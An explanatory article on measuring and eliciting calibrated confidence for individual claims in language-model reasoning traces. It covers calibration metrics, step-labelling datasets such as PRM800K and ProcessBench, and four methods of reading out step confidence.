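# Eliciting calibrated confidence from a language model in the steps of its own reasoning

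## What calibrated reasoning steps are and why their labels are missing

Most current large language models write at length before giving a final answer. The text between the question and that answer is the reasoning trace. It divides into steps, each a sentence, a line of algebra or a paragraph. Most steps make at least one claim, a statement that can be true or false, such as "91 is prime" or "Kurosawa won in 1980".

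Step confidence is the probability that a model states for one such claim, or that researchers estimate from its outputs. The steps are calibrated when about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires a record of which claims were true. Final answers often come with such a record, but the claims inside a trace almost never do, and this causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

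### A right answer from a wrong date

In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The question comes from JEMHopQA, a Japanese benchmark whose questions each require combining two or three facts. The model correctly answered Kurosawa, citing as evidence that Tarantino first won in 1994 with *Pulp Fiction* and Kurosawa in 1980 with *Kagemusha*. The benchmark's annotation gives 1951 for Kurosawa's first win. The model's answer is still correct because 1980, like any other year before 1994, puts Kurosawa first.

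The model did worse in a longer, free-form trace for the same question. It compared Kurosawa's supposed win in 1980 with a Tarantino win in 2013. Both dates were wrong, but it still named the right director. A grader who checks only final answers would mark both traces as correct.

The model gave a confidence of 0.9 to Tarantino's date and 0.3 to Kurosawa's, which was the one it got wrong. Its confidence of 0.8 in the answer, "Kurosawa", was sensible because the answer was right, but it doesn't reveal the error in the evidence. The researchers chose this single example to explain their method, and their measurements of how often it works belong with the methods of elicitation.

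Correct answers with faulty evidence are common, though. Ishii and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by the same four researchers that found them in 31% of instances on the same benchmark. That figure comes from manual checks of models from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to the rate in today's models. Still, it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it were sound.

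### Four ways to compare confidence with truth

The table below lists ten invented claims and a confidence for each. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Claim | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 102 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A leap year has 366 days | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
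| The square root of 169 is 13 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 143 = 11 × 13 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 91 is prime | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 127 is prime | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 to the power 11 is 2,048 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 221 is prime | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1900 was a leap year | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 to the power 7 is 2,178 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.60** | **0.225** |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, here 0.225. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 1 to every correct step and 0 to every incorrect one scores 0, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. On average, a model scores best by reporting the probability it actually assigns, which is why the score is also used in training.

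*Calibration* compares groups of claims. Of the five claims at 0.9, four are true, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. Of the five at 0.6, two are true, so the accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages these gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the claims:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

Real confidences take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. It also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. In the table, overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, which equals the ECE only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups.

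*Discrimination* is how well the confidences separate true claims from false ones, regardless of their scale. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly drawn true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with a tie counting as half. Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the false claim has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The area is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

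Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Suppose that the model had said 0.6 for all ten claims. Six of the ten are true, so its ECE would be zero, and yet its discrimination would be 0.5 and nobody could use it to find a wrong date. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before. Now suppose instead that somebody replaces every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4. The ECE again falls to zero, the discrimination stays at 0.71, and the Brier score improves to 0.20. Bad calibration is therefore easy to repair for anyone who knows that four of the first five claims and two of the other five were true. Without labels nobody knows that. (Ten claims are also far too few in practice, since one changed outcome in a group of five moves its accuracy by 0.2.)

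### Why answers have labels and steps do not

A program can check any model's final answer to a problem against the same stored answer, but the reasoning steps differ in each attempt, so each attempt needs its own step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked with MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. They could check all the answers automatically but needed people to label the steps. Their training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or some 67 labels per problem, compared with one entry per problem in an answer key. All the solutions came from a single model, so the labels do not apply to another model's traces. Some steps in these solutions are also unlabeled, because the researchers chose to supervise only up to the first incorrect step.

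Those solutions were short, with about eleven labels each. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 173,000 tokens (word fragments) per task on the firm's main set of tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon produced 123,000. Not all of that output is reasoning, but at thirty tokens to a sentence, 173,000 tokens would be more than 5,000 sentences for one task, too many for anyone to pay a person to label.

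More money would not solve the whole problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Their labels then partly depend on that model's judgment, and if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the trace, the labels will be wrong in the same places.

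Some steps also can't be judged true or false. For example, "Let's call the numerator x", a step from one of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues show, just introduces notation. Their labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant "correct and reasonable", negative could mean either incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral was for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. Because the marks depend on whether a step is reasonable as well as whether it is correct, a probability that matches them is not quite the probability that a claim is true.

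Other claims are definite but still have no answer key. A model repairing a company's software may write that a particular cache is causing a crash, or that a change will not affect other users. An engineer might need days to confirm the first claim, and perhaps no one can confirm the second until the change has been in use for some time. Yang and colleagues list open-ended questions and complex agent interactions among the tasks that have no deterministic check.

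### What step confidence would be good for

The most obvious use of step-level confidence is finding errors. Instead of reading all 5,000 sentences of a model's reasoning, a reviewer can read the twenty with the lowest confidence. This requires only discrimination, which means giving incorrect steps lower confidence than correct ones, because only the order matters.

A model also needs calibration to decide when to stop or ask someone. If checking a claim costs $1 and always catches an error, while a missed error costs $20, then leaving a claim unchecked has an expected loss of $20 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the claim is true. Checking is therefore worthwhile whenever p is below 0.95. A model that states 0.97 for claims that are true only 88% of the time will skip the check and lose an average of $1.40 each time. Michael and colleagues argue more generally that people must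 be able to trust stated confidence if autonomous systems are to identify when they are too uncertain to act.

Small errors in calibration also compound over a solution. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The product is the probability that every step is right, provided each step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. Twenty steps at 0.99 give 0.82, but if the true probability is 0.95 per step, all twenty are right only 36% of the time. An error of four percentage points would hardly matter for a single answer, but over twenty steps it makes a solution that probably contains a mistake look likely to be right.

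People cannot check some work at all, and can check other work only in small samples. A trustworthy probability on each claim would let a supervisor rely on some parts of this work and not others, but confidence is also hardest to test here. Yang and colleagues warn that training feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

### From 2022 to the end of 2026

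Research on step confidence grew out of two lines of work on models that are now long outdated. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed estimating a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to the text it generates. A year later Lightman and colleagues used their own step labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. They used it to pick the best of many solutions from a model built on GPT-4, and 78.2% of the picks on 500 test problems had the right answer. A reward model trained only on whole solutions did worse. But this tested only ranking, and a process reward model can rank solutions well even if the steps it scores at 0.9 are right much less than 90% of the time.

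*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures a related habit, guessing, in final answers. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and no penalty for declining to answer. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides those responses into wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

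In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. So OpenAI's newer flagship guesses more often than its predecessor, although only one other model scores higher on factual knowledge. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and amounts to under 5% of the whole test.

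These rates are calculated without any stated probabilities, so they don't measure calibration, although they are often mistaken for a measure of it. If a model internally assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 and gives it anyway, its rate goes up whenever the answer is wrong, even if the answers it assigns 0.3 are right exactly 30% of the time.

Michael and colleagues asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for probabilities. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy science questions, most of the models were underconfident. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models on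 the lifespan questions, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150, so newer models may well have narrowed the gap further. If difficulty has the same effect on reasoning steps, confidence will be most inflated on the hard claims, which people are also least able to label.

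## Splitting the reasoning into claims and deciding what each probability is about

A score of 0.9 beside a line of algebra could be the probability that the line is true, that it follows from the line above, or that the model will reach the right answer from there. It could also apply to that line alone or to the whole paragraph around it. Researchers differ on both what the score means and how much text it covers, and these choices can change whether the same scores look well calibrated.

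### How finely to cut the trace

The coarsest option is a single probability that the whole chain of reasoning is correct. This requires no splitting, but it doesn't show where an error is. It also stops being useful as traces get longer. A trace of 5,000 sentences almost certainly contains at least one error, so a calibrated probability that everything is right would be near zero for nearly every trace of that length.

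Paragraphs are easy to find because models put line breaks between them. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve models and found that line breaks did not reliably separate steps. Some solutions were split into many short fragments, while others had long paragraphs that combined several arguments. The researchers used a language model to redo the breaks. The model also changed the content of under 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers removed those whose final answer changed.

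A paragraph may contain four true claims and one false one, and even a single sentence can mix different kinds of statement. One solution in Lightman and colleagues' paper includes the line "But this is not odd, so I need to find another one." The first half is a claim about the number 4, and the second half is a plan. An atomic claim contains just one assertion, but extracting it removes its context. A reader can't judge "this is not odd" until "this" is replaced with 4, or "the denominator is 3x − 7" without the definition of x.

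One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Another is to give the checker the earlier steps that the claim depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. When asked to find these premises in solutions to mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of them, but 19% to 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. Extra premises do less harm than missing ones, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check. Judging each step with only its premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

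The strictest unit is the subject-relation-object triplet, such as (Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m). A program can match triplets one to one with annotated evidence and count how often the same triplet recurs when the model answers again, which is harder with free-text claims. But triplets can't easily express conditions such as "if" or "unless", and they omit the inference. In the Kurosawa example, they include the two dates but not the comparison between them. They work well for questions that need two or three facts but would work badly for a proof.

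Ishii and colleagues report that triplets gave better calibration and discrimination than whole chains. However, they compared a confidence that the model stated for the chain with triplet confidences from several methods, including repeated sampling, which weakens their evidence. When the model stated both confidences, the expected calibration error was 0.297 for triplets and 0.295 for chains with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.316 and 0.285 with Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.508 and 0.516 with Phi-4. Using triplets therefore did almost nothing to improve calibration by itself, though it did improve discrimination for two of the three models.

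How the reasoning is split into claims also affects the calibration measurement. A model that restates one true fact nine times adds nine easy successes to its record, so whoever measures calibration should drop the repeats. Otherwise, a model trained on the score might learn to pad its reasoning with safe claims.

### Steps that assert nothing

The line "I can try some values of t + 1 and see if they work", from the same printed solution, is a plan and makes no claim. The next line, which begins "if t + 1 = 3", makes a conditional claim. Similarly, in a proof by contradiction, every line after "suppose that the root is a fraction" may be false by itself but correct as a consequence of the assumption. The cleanest treatment is to attach the assumption to each claim that depends on it, and to give no probability to plans, questions and assumptions.

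Most labelling schemes mark every step, and their labels mix truth with usefulness. In PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, labellers were told to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and made progress. A correct, easily checked step that made no progress was "neutral". *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, has a middle grade of "OK" for steps that only restate something or offer encouragement such as "Good job!". A step that would take extensive effort to verify gets "BAD", even if it is true. A probability trained to match these grades would be low for claims that are hard to check.

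Judges also disagree about whether a step is useful. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for documents before they answer, and a second audit compared its labels with those of a frontier model. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer. It was only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, where the question was whether the step provided "new useful information". The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up just 10% of the audit.

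### Three probabilities for one step

Let q be the question and s₁, …, sₜ the steps so far. A probability attached to step sₜ can have any of these targets:

- *Truth*: what sₜ asserts is the case.
- *Validity*: sₜ follows from q and the steps before it, whether or not those steps are true.
- *Prefix success*: a given model that continues from q, s₁, …, sₜ will end with the correct answer.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a faulty trace that shows how the three differ. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The correct answer is 14. The probabilities below are invented examples of what a careful judge might give.

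| Step | Truth | Validity | Prefix success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the numerator be x | none | none | 0.95 |
| 2. The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3. So x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 4. So 5x = 9x − 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 5. So x = 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Step 3 miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, and step 4 multiplies 3 by 7 and gets 20. Step 5 then correctly solves the wrong equation. Its prefix success is above zero because the model may substitute 5 into the question, get 5/8 instead of 2/5, and start again. If step 5 had read "so x = 14", its truth would be 0.99, its validity 0.01, and its prefix success close to 1.

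Prefix success depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a particular language model, and a stronger model could recover from more of the bad prefixes. It is also the only one of the three that depends on chance, since the same model may succeed on one continuation and fail on the next.

The targets often get mixed up. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that the term "process reward model" covers both models that judge whether a step is correct and models that predict eventual success. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), reports that skill at spotting invalid steps correlated across models with skill at picking solutions with right answers (R² = 0.69). But among models built on the same base, those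 trained on prefix success were much worse at finding invalid steps.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had no step labels and scored the confidence at every step, based on token probabilities, against the final answer, a mismatch Zhao acknowledges. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, but these figures measure how well confidence predicts a correct final answer. They are no evidence about whether the steps were true, so they don't show that confidence in later steps is less well calibrated. The trend is also doubtful, because Zhao describes the error as rising at every position but reports a rank correlation of 0.27 across the eight positions, where a steady rise would give 1.

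Someone deciding whether to rely on a claim needs the probability that it is true. The probability that a step is valid is more useful for finding which step introduced a mistake, and the probability of prefix success is more useful for deciding whether to let the model continue or make it start again.

### What happens after the first mistake

Until the first error, a valid step is also true, because it follows from true steps. After the error, a valid step can be false. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Whether those later lines count as correct depends on whether the annotator is judging validity or truth. Many researchers avoid this problem by asking only for the first error.

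A definition of an error can combine two targets. *AutoPRM* (2024), following a 2022 study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, defines a significant error as a step where the reasoning is incorrect, or after which the correct solution can't be reached unless someone revises the step. The first condition concerns correctness, and the second is close to prefix success.

Researchers also differ in how they treat the later steps. Lightman and colleagues left them unlabelled. *AutoPRM* marks them all incorrect, as does *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which labels proofs with the help of the proof checker Lean. The benchmark PRMBench marks only the steps that contain errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels every step by whether it is valid given what comes before it.

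The rule for labeling steps after an error can change whether a model appears calibrated. Suppose a 20-step trace has an error at step 5, and the later steps follow correctly from the steps before them. If labeling stops at the error, 4 of 5 labeled steps are correct, or 80%. If the error and every step after it count as wrong, 4 of 20 are correct, or 20%. If only the error counts as wrong, 19 of 20 are correct, or 95%. A model that gives every step a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated under the first rule, overconfident by 60 percentage points under the second, and underconfident by 15 under the third.

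Mukherjee and colleagues use their premise links to distinguish native errors, which are mistakes made in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are sound inferences from a wrong premise. If only 6 of the 15 later steps depend on the slip, the other 9 still count as correct, so 13 of the 20 steps, or 65%, are true.

The first-error convention handles self-correction poorly. A model that notices its slip and writes "wait, the question says 2/5" has made a true and useful statement, but a rule that marks every step after the first error as wrong would reject it. *VersaPRM* allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were not designed for traces with hesitation and backtracking. Today's reasoning models backtrack often, so labelling each claim as true or false suits them better, although it requires many more labels.

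### What annotators marked in PRM800K and ProcessBench

PRM800K contains the 800,000 labels left from 1,085,590 after the researchers removed quality-control questions and unfinished work. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them toward one method. To qualify, they had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. This threshold doesn't measure how well labellers agreed with one another.

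The solutions are also unusual because, for about 95% of the labels, the researchers chose ones that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. A model calibrated on these traces may well be underconfident on ordinary ones, where convincing mistakes are rarer.

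ProcessBench is smaller and more carefully labelled, with 3,400 solutions from Qwen and Llama models. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or marked the solution as correct. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, they had reference solutions, because they hesitated on hard problems without them. Three annotators judged each solution, joined by a fourth and fifth if needed for three to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed.

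| Source of problems | Solutions kept | Right answers with a faulty step | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that were kept. If the discarded ones are included, the first three experts agreed on somewhat less than half of the solutions they read. Removing the disputed solutions makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases on which a sensible judge would give a middling probability. We can therefore learn little about such cases from calibration on ProcessBench.

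Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested recent models on ProcessBench, scoring each by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7, and a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K scored 83.0. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the same two models scored 85.4 and 57.0. The near-tie on ProcessBench may partly reflect its labelling rules. A missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so a model can lose points by being stricter than the annotators.

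### Multiplying step probabilities

If a verifier gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, each conditional on the earlier steps being correct, the probability that all three are correct is their product, 0.684. Gadetsky and colleagues also multiply conditional probabilities to find where the first error is likely to be. The first error is at step 2 if step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It is at step 1 with probability 0.1 and at step 3 with probability 0.036. These three probabilities and the 0.684 for no error add up to 1.

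Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives wrong results when the claims depend on each other. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to having set up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 correctly and 1 to the algebra that follows. Then "5x = 6x − 14" and "x = 14" also have a probability of 0.9 each. The product of the three is 0.729, but the claims are either all true or all false, so the probability that all are true is 0.9. The conditional probabilities are 0.9, 1 and 1, which multiply to the correct 0.9. The product of unconditional probabilities can also be too high. If an equation has exactly one root, "the root is 3" and "the root is 5" may each have a probability of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25, but they can't both be true.

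On their own, the unconditional probabilities of n claims only set limits on the probability that all the claims are true. That probability is at most the smallest of the n probabilities, and at least their sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. For twenty claims at 0.95 each, the limits are 0.95 and 0. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36, which is correct if the claims are independent, but steps in an argument rarely are.

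Labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so each labelled step follows steps that the labellers had accepted. A model trained on these labels therefore learns roughly the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, which is what the product requires. Its outputs for steps after a mistake can't be interpreted this way. Some researchers score a solution by its lowest step probability instead of the product. Lightman and colleagues found that this made little difference when choosing between solutions (77.6% correct instead of 78.2%), but the minimum is generally too high as a probability that the whole solution is correct.

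You et al. calculate a probability for each step by averaging the conditional judgements over the possible combinations of sound earlier claims. Suppose step 4 of the faulty trace has a 10% chance of being sound, and "x = 5" in step 5 follows with probability 0.99 when step 4 is available and 0.02 when it is not. Step 5 then scores 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.12. A long trace has too many combinations to list, so the method samples them. It keeps or drops each claim at random according to its probability, uses the claims it kept to judge the next one, and repeats the whole process.

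For a trace with 20 derived claims, 335 repetitions are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its exact average with 95% probability. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the average will still be wrong if the model misjudges which claims follow from others. A true claim can also score low if it doesn't follow from the others. On long synthetic chains the method reached an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the alternatives, but on PRMBench it did no better than a model that judged the whole chain at once.

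### What 70% means for a mathematical claim

The claim "221 is prime" is false whether or not anyone has checked it. The standard laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction 0, so they seem to rule out giving such a claim a probability of 0.7. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes a 1967 passage in which the statistician Leonard Savage points out that, absurdly, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would be obliged to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking discusses the same example in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), an essay first published in 1967, and proposes requiring certainty about a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is one.

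Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* describes it as uncertainty about computations, and gives the example of whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). The sensible probability is 0.5, even though the answer is fixed.

The number 221 shows how such a probability can be right or wrong. Of the whole numbers up to 1,000, 400 are not divisible by 2 or 5, and 166 of those are prime. Somebody who has looked only at the last digit of 221 should therefore give "221 is prime" a probability of about 0.42. Ruling out 3 as well leaves 266 numbers, of which 165 are prime, so the probability rises to 0.62. Ruling out 7 leaves 228, of which 164 are prime, and the probability rises to 0.72. Trying 13 shows that 221 = 13 × 17, and the probability drops to 0. The earlier probabilities were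 still correct, because each was the frequency of primes among the numbers that had passed the same tests.

A confidence of 70% in a mathematical claim means that about 70% of the claims the model can't tell apart from it, after the same amount of computation, are true. The right confidence depends on how the claims arise. If an examiner picks composite numbers with no small factors, a confidence of 0.72 that one of them is prime is far too high. It also depends on whether the model states it before or after a check, because only a confidence stated afterward can take the result into account.

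Another interpretation uses bets. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproven statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner with a probability of 0.7 will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. The prices are good if no trader who computes efficiently and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them over time. This standard doesn't require the reasoner to know every logical truth, but it applies only in the long run and gives no assurance about a particular claim today.

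The same researchers describe a problem with measuring calibration for such claims in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). A reasoner could correctly give 50% to each of a billion sentences so closely related that nearly all of them turn out true together, and its record would then look miscalibrated even though every probability was reasonable. The researchers turn to other calibration properties instead of the natural correction, checking conditional probabilities, because those may not be reasonable either. Related claims distort the record of a reasoning trace in the same way, on a smaller scale. If thirty claims in a trace all depend on one intermediate value, they succeed or fail together, and a thousand claims from about thirty such traces carry little more information about calibration than thirty independent claims.

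## Getting the model to state or reveal a confidence for each step

Once a researcher has chosen the claims and decided what each probability is about, there are four common ways to get a number out of the model. The researcher can read the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask it for a number, have it write the step again several times and count how often the versions agree, or train a small classifier on its internal activity. The four methods can give widely different results for the same claim.

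### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Ishii and colleagues turn these probabilities into a confidence by taking the geometric mean over the n tokens of a claim:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the model writes "x = 14" as three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 1 and 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.77, although the model gave only 0.5 to the number, which is the part most likely to be wrong. In a longer claim, that low probability would affect the mean even less.

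A bigger problem is that these are the probabilities of particular wordings. Even when all the likely continuations give the same result, the model may split its probability between "x = 14" and "the numerator is 14", which lowers the score. The probabilities also depend on everything written so far, so a false line that follows from an earlier mistake can score close to 1.

Another formula, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It averages the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens at a position and reverses the sign. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the others are then very negative. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) averages this over the tokens of a step, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. With k = 2, a token with probability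 0.99 would score 0.43 if the next most likely token had probability 0.001. The score isn't a probability, though it may help to rank steps.

Zhao tried four formulas for turning the average log-probability of a first step into a number between 0 and 1. All four ranked the 300 test problems identically, but their expected calibration error (ECE), measured against whether the final answer was correct, ranged from 0.133 to 0.265. One formula gave all 300 problems scores between 0.802 and 0.818. The ECE of token probabilities therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of formula.

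### Stated numbers and words

The most direct method is to ask the model for its confidence. In one of Ishii and colleagues' prompts, the model writes each triplet followed by a confidence from 0.00 to 1.00, then the answer with its own confidence. Another prompt replaces the numbers with thirteen phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost impossible". *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bands that each pair a phrase with a range, such as "almost certain" with 0.9 to 1.0.

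Asking a model for its confidence lets us specify in the prompt whether we mean confidence in truth, validity or prefix success. But the reply is also generated text, and the model may habitually choose high numbers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence bands more than 80% of the time, though only 72% of its answers were right.

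### Agreement among resampled steps

The third method tests whether the model would write the same thing again. For step sᵢ, Gani and colleagues give the model the question and the steps before sᵢ, sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and check each one for consistency with the original step:

confidence in sᵢ = (number of consistent continuations) / 10

Starting from the same prefix matters because two complete traces for a hard problem may have few steps in common. For their short factual questions, Ishii and colleagues instead sampled ten complete responses and counted how many contained a given triplet.

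Resampling takes a lot of computation. Gani and colleagues test at most 20 steps per trace, which can still require 40,000 extra tokens and 200 comparisons. Testing every sentence of a 5,000-sentence trace could take ten million tokens. Ten samples per step also give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If the true rate is 0.8, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Agreement across samples measures only how consistently the model repeats a step. If the model makes the same mistake in all ten samples, that step gets a confidence of 1. A true step can score low because the model had several equally good ways to continue.

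Zhao instead samples five completions from each prefix and compares their final answers. Entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures the spread of these answers, where p(a) is the share of completions that end in answer a. On 1,319 grade-school problems, 93.2% of the traces in which entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance ended in the right answer, compared with 81.7% of the others. Entropy can show where in a trace the final answer becomes less certain, but it doesn't measure confidence in the individual steps.

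### Probes on hidden states

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that turns hidden states into a probability. In the simplest case,

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state at the end of a step, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers collect steps with labels and adjust w and b until the outputs fit them, without changing the language model. The probability refers to whatever the labels mark, such as truth or prefix success.

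| Readout | Access needed | Extra computation for each step | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | None |
| Resampling | Text, and a way to continue from a chosen prefix | About ten continuations and ten comparisons | None |
| Probe | Hidden states | One pass through a small classifier | A training set |

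Access to token probabilities can determine which method a researcher can use. Ishii and colleagues had none for Llama 4 Maverick or Phi-4 because their cloud service did not provide them.

### Asking during the trace or afterwards

A model can state its confidence in each claim as it writes or after it has finished. Ishii and colleagues compared three arrangements on 120 questions. After rescaling, the ECE for the evidence was 0.101 when the model wrote claims and confidences together, 0.130 when it wrote the confidences after the answer but in the same message, and 0.246 when it gave them in a separate message. Discrimination fell in the same order. The sample is small, but the gap between using the same message and a separate one is large.

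In a larger test, there was little sign that asking for confidence ratings along the way disturbed the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini answered 66.6% of the questions correctly when it gave evidence without confidence ratings and 65.4% when it also rated its confidence in the evidence and the answer. The other two models' accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

A model that rates a step later in its reasoning can have more information than it had when it wrote the step. For example, it might call 221 prime and then find a factor ten lines later. Anyone who compares early and late confidences should therefore record when the model gave each one.

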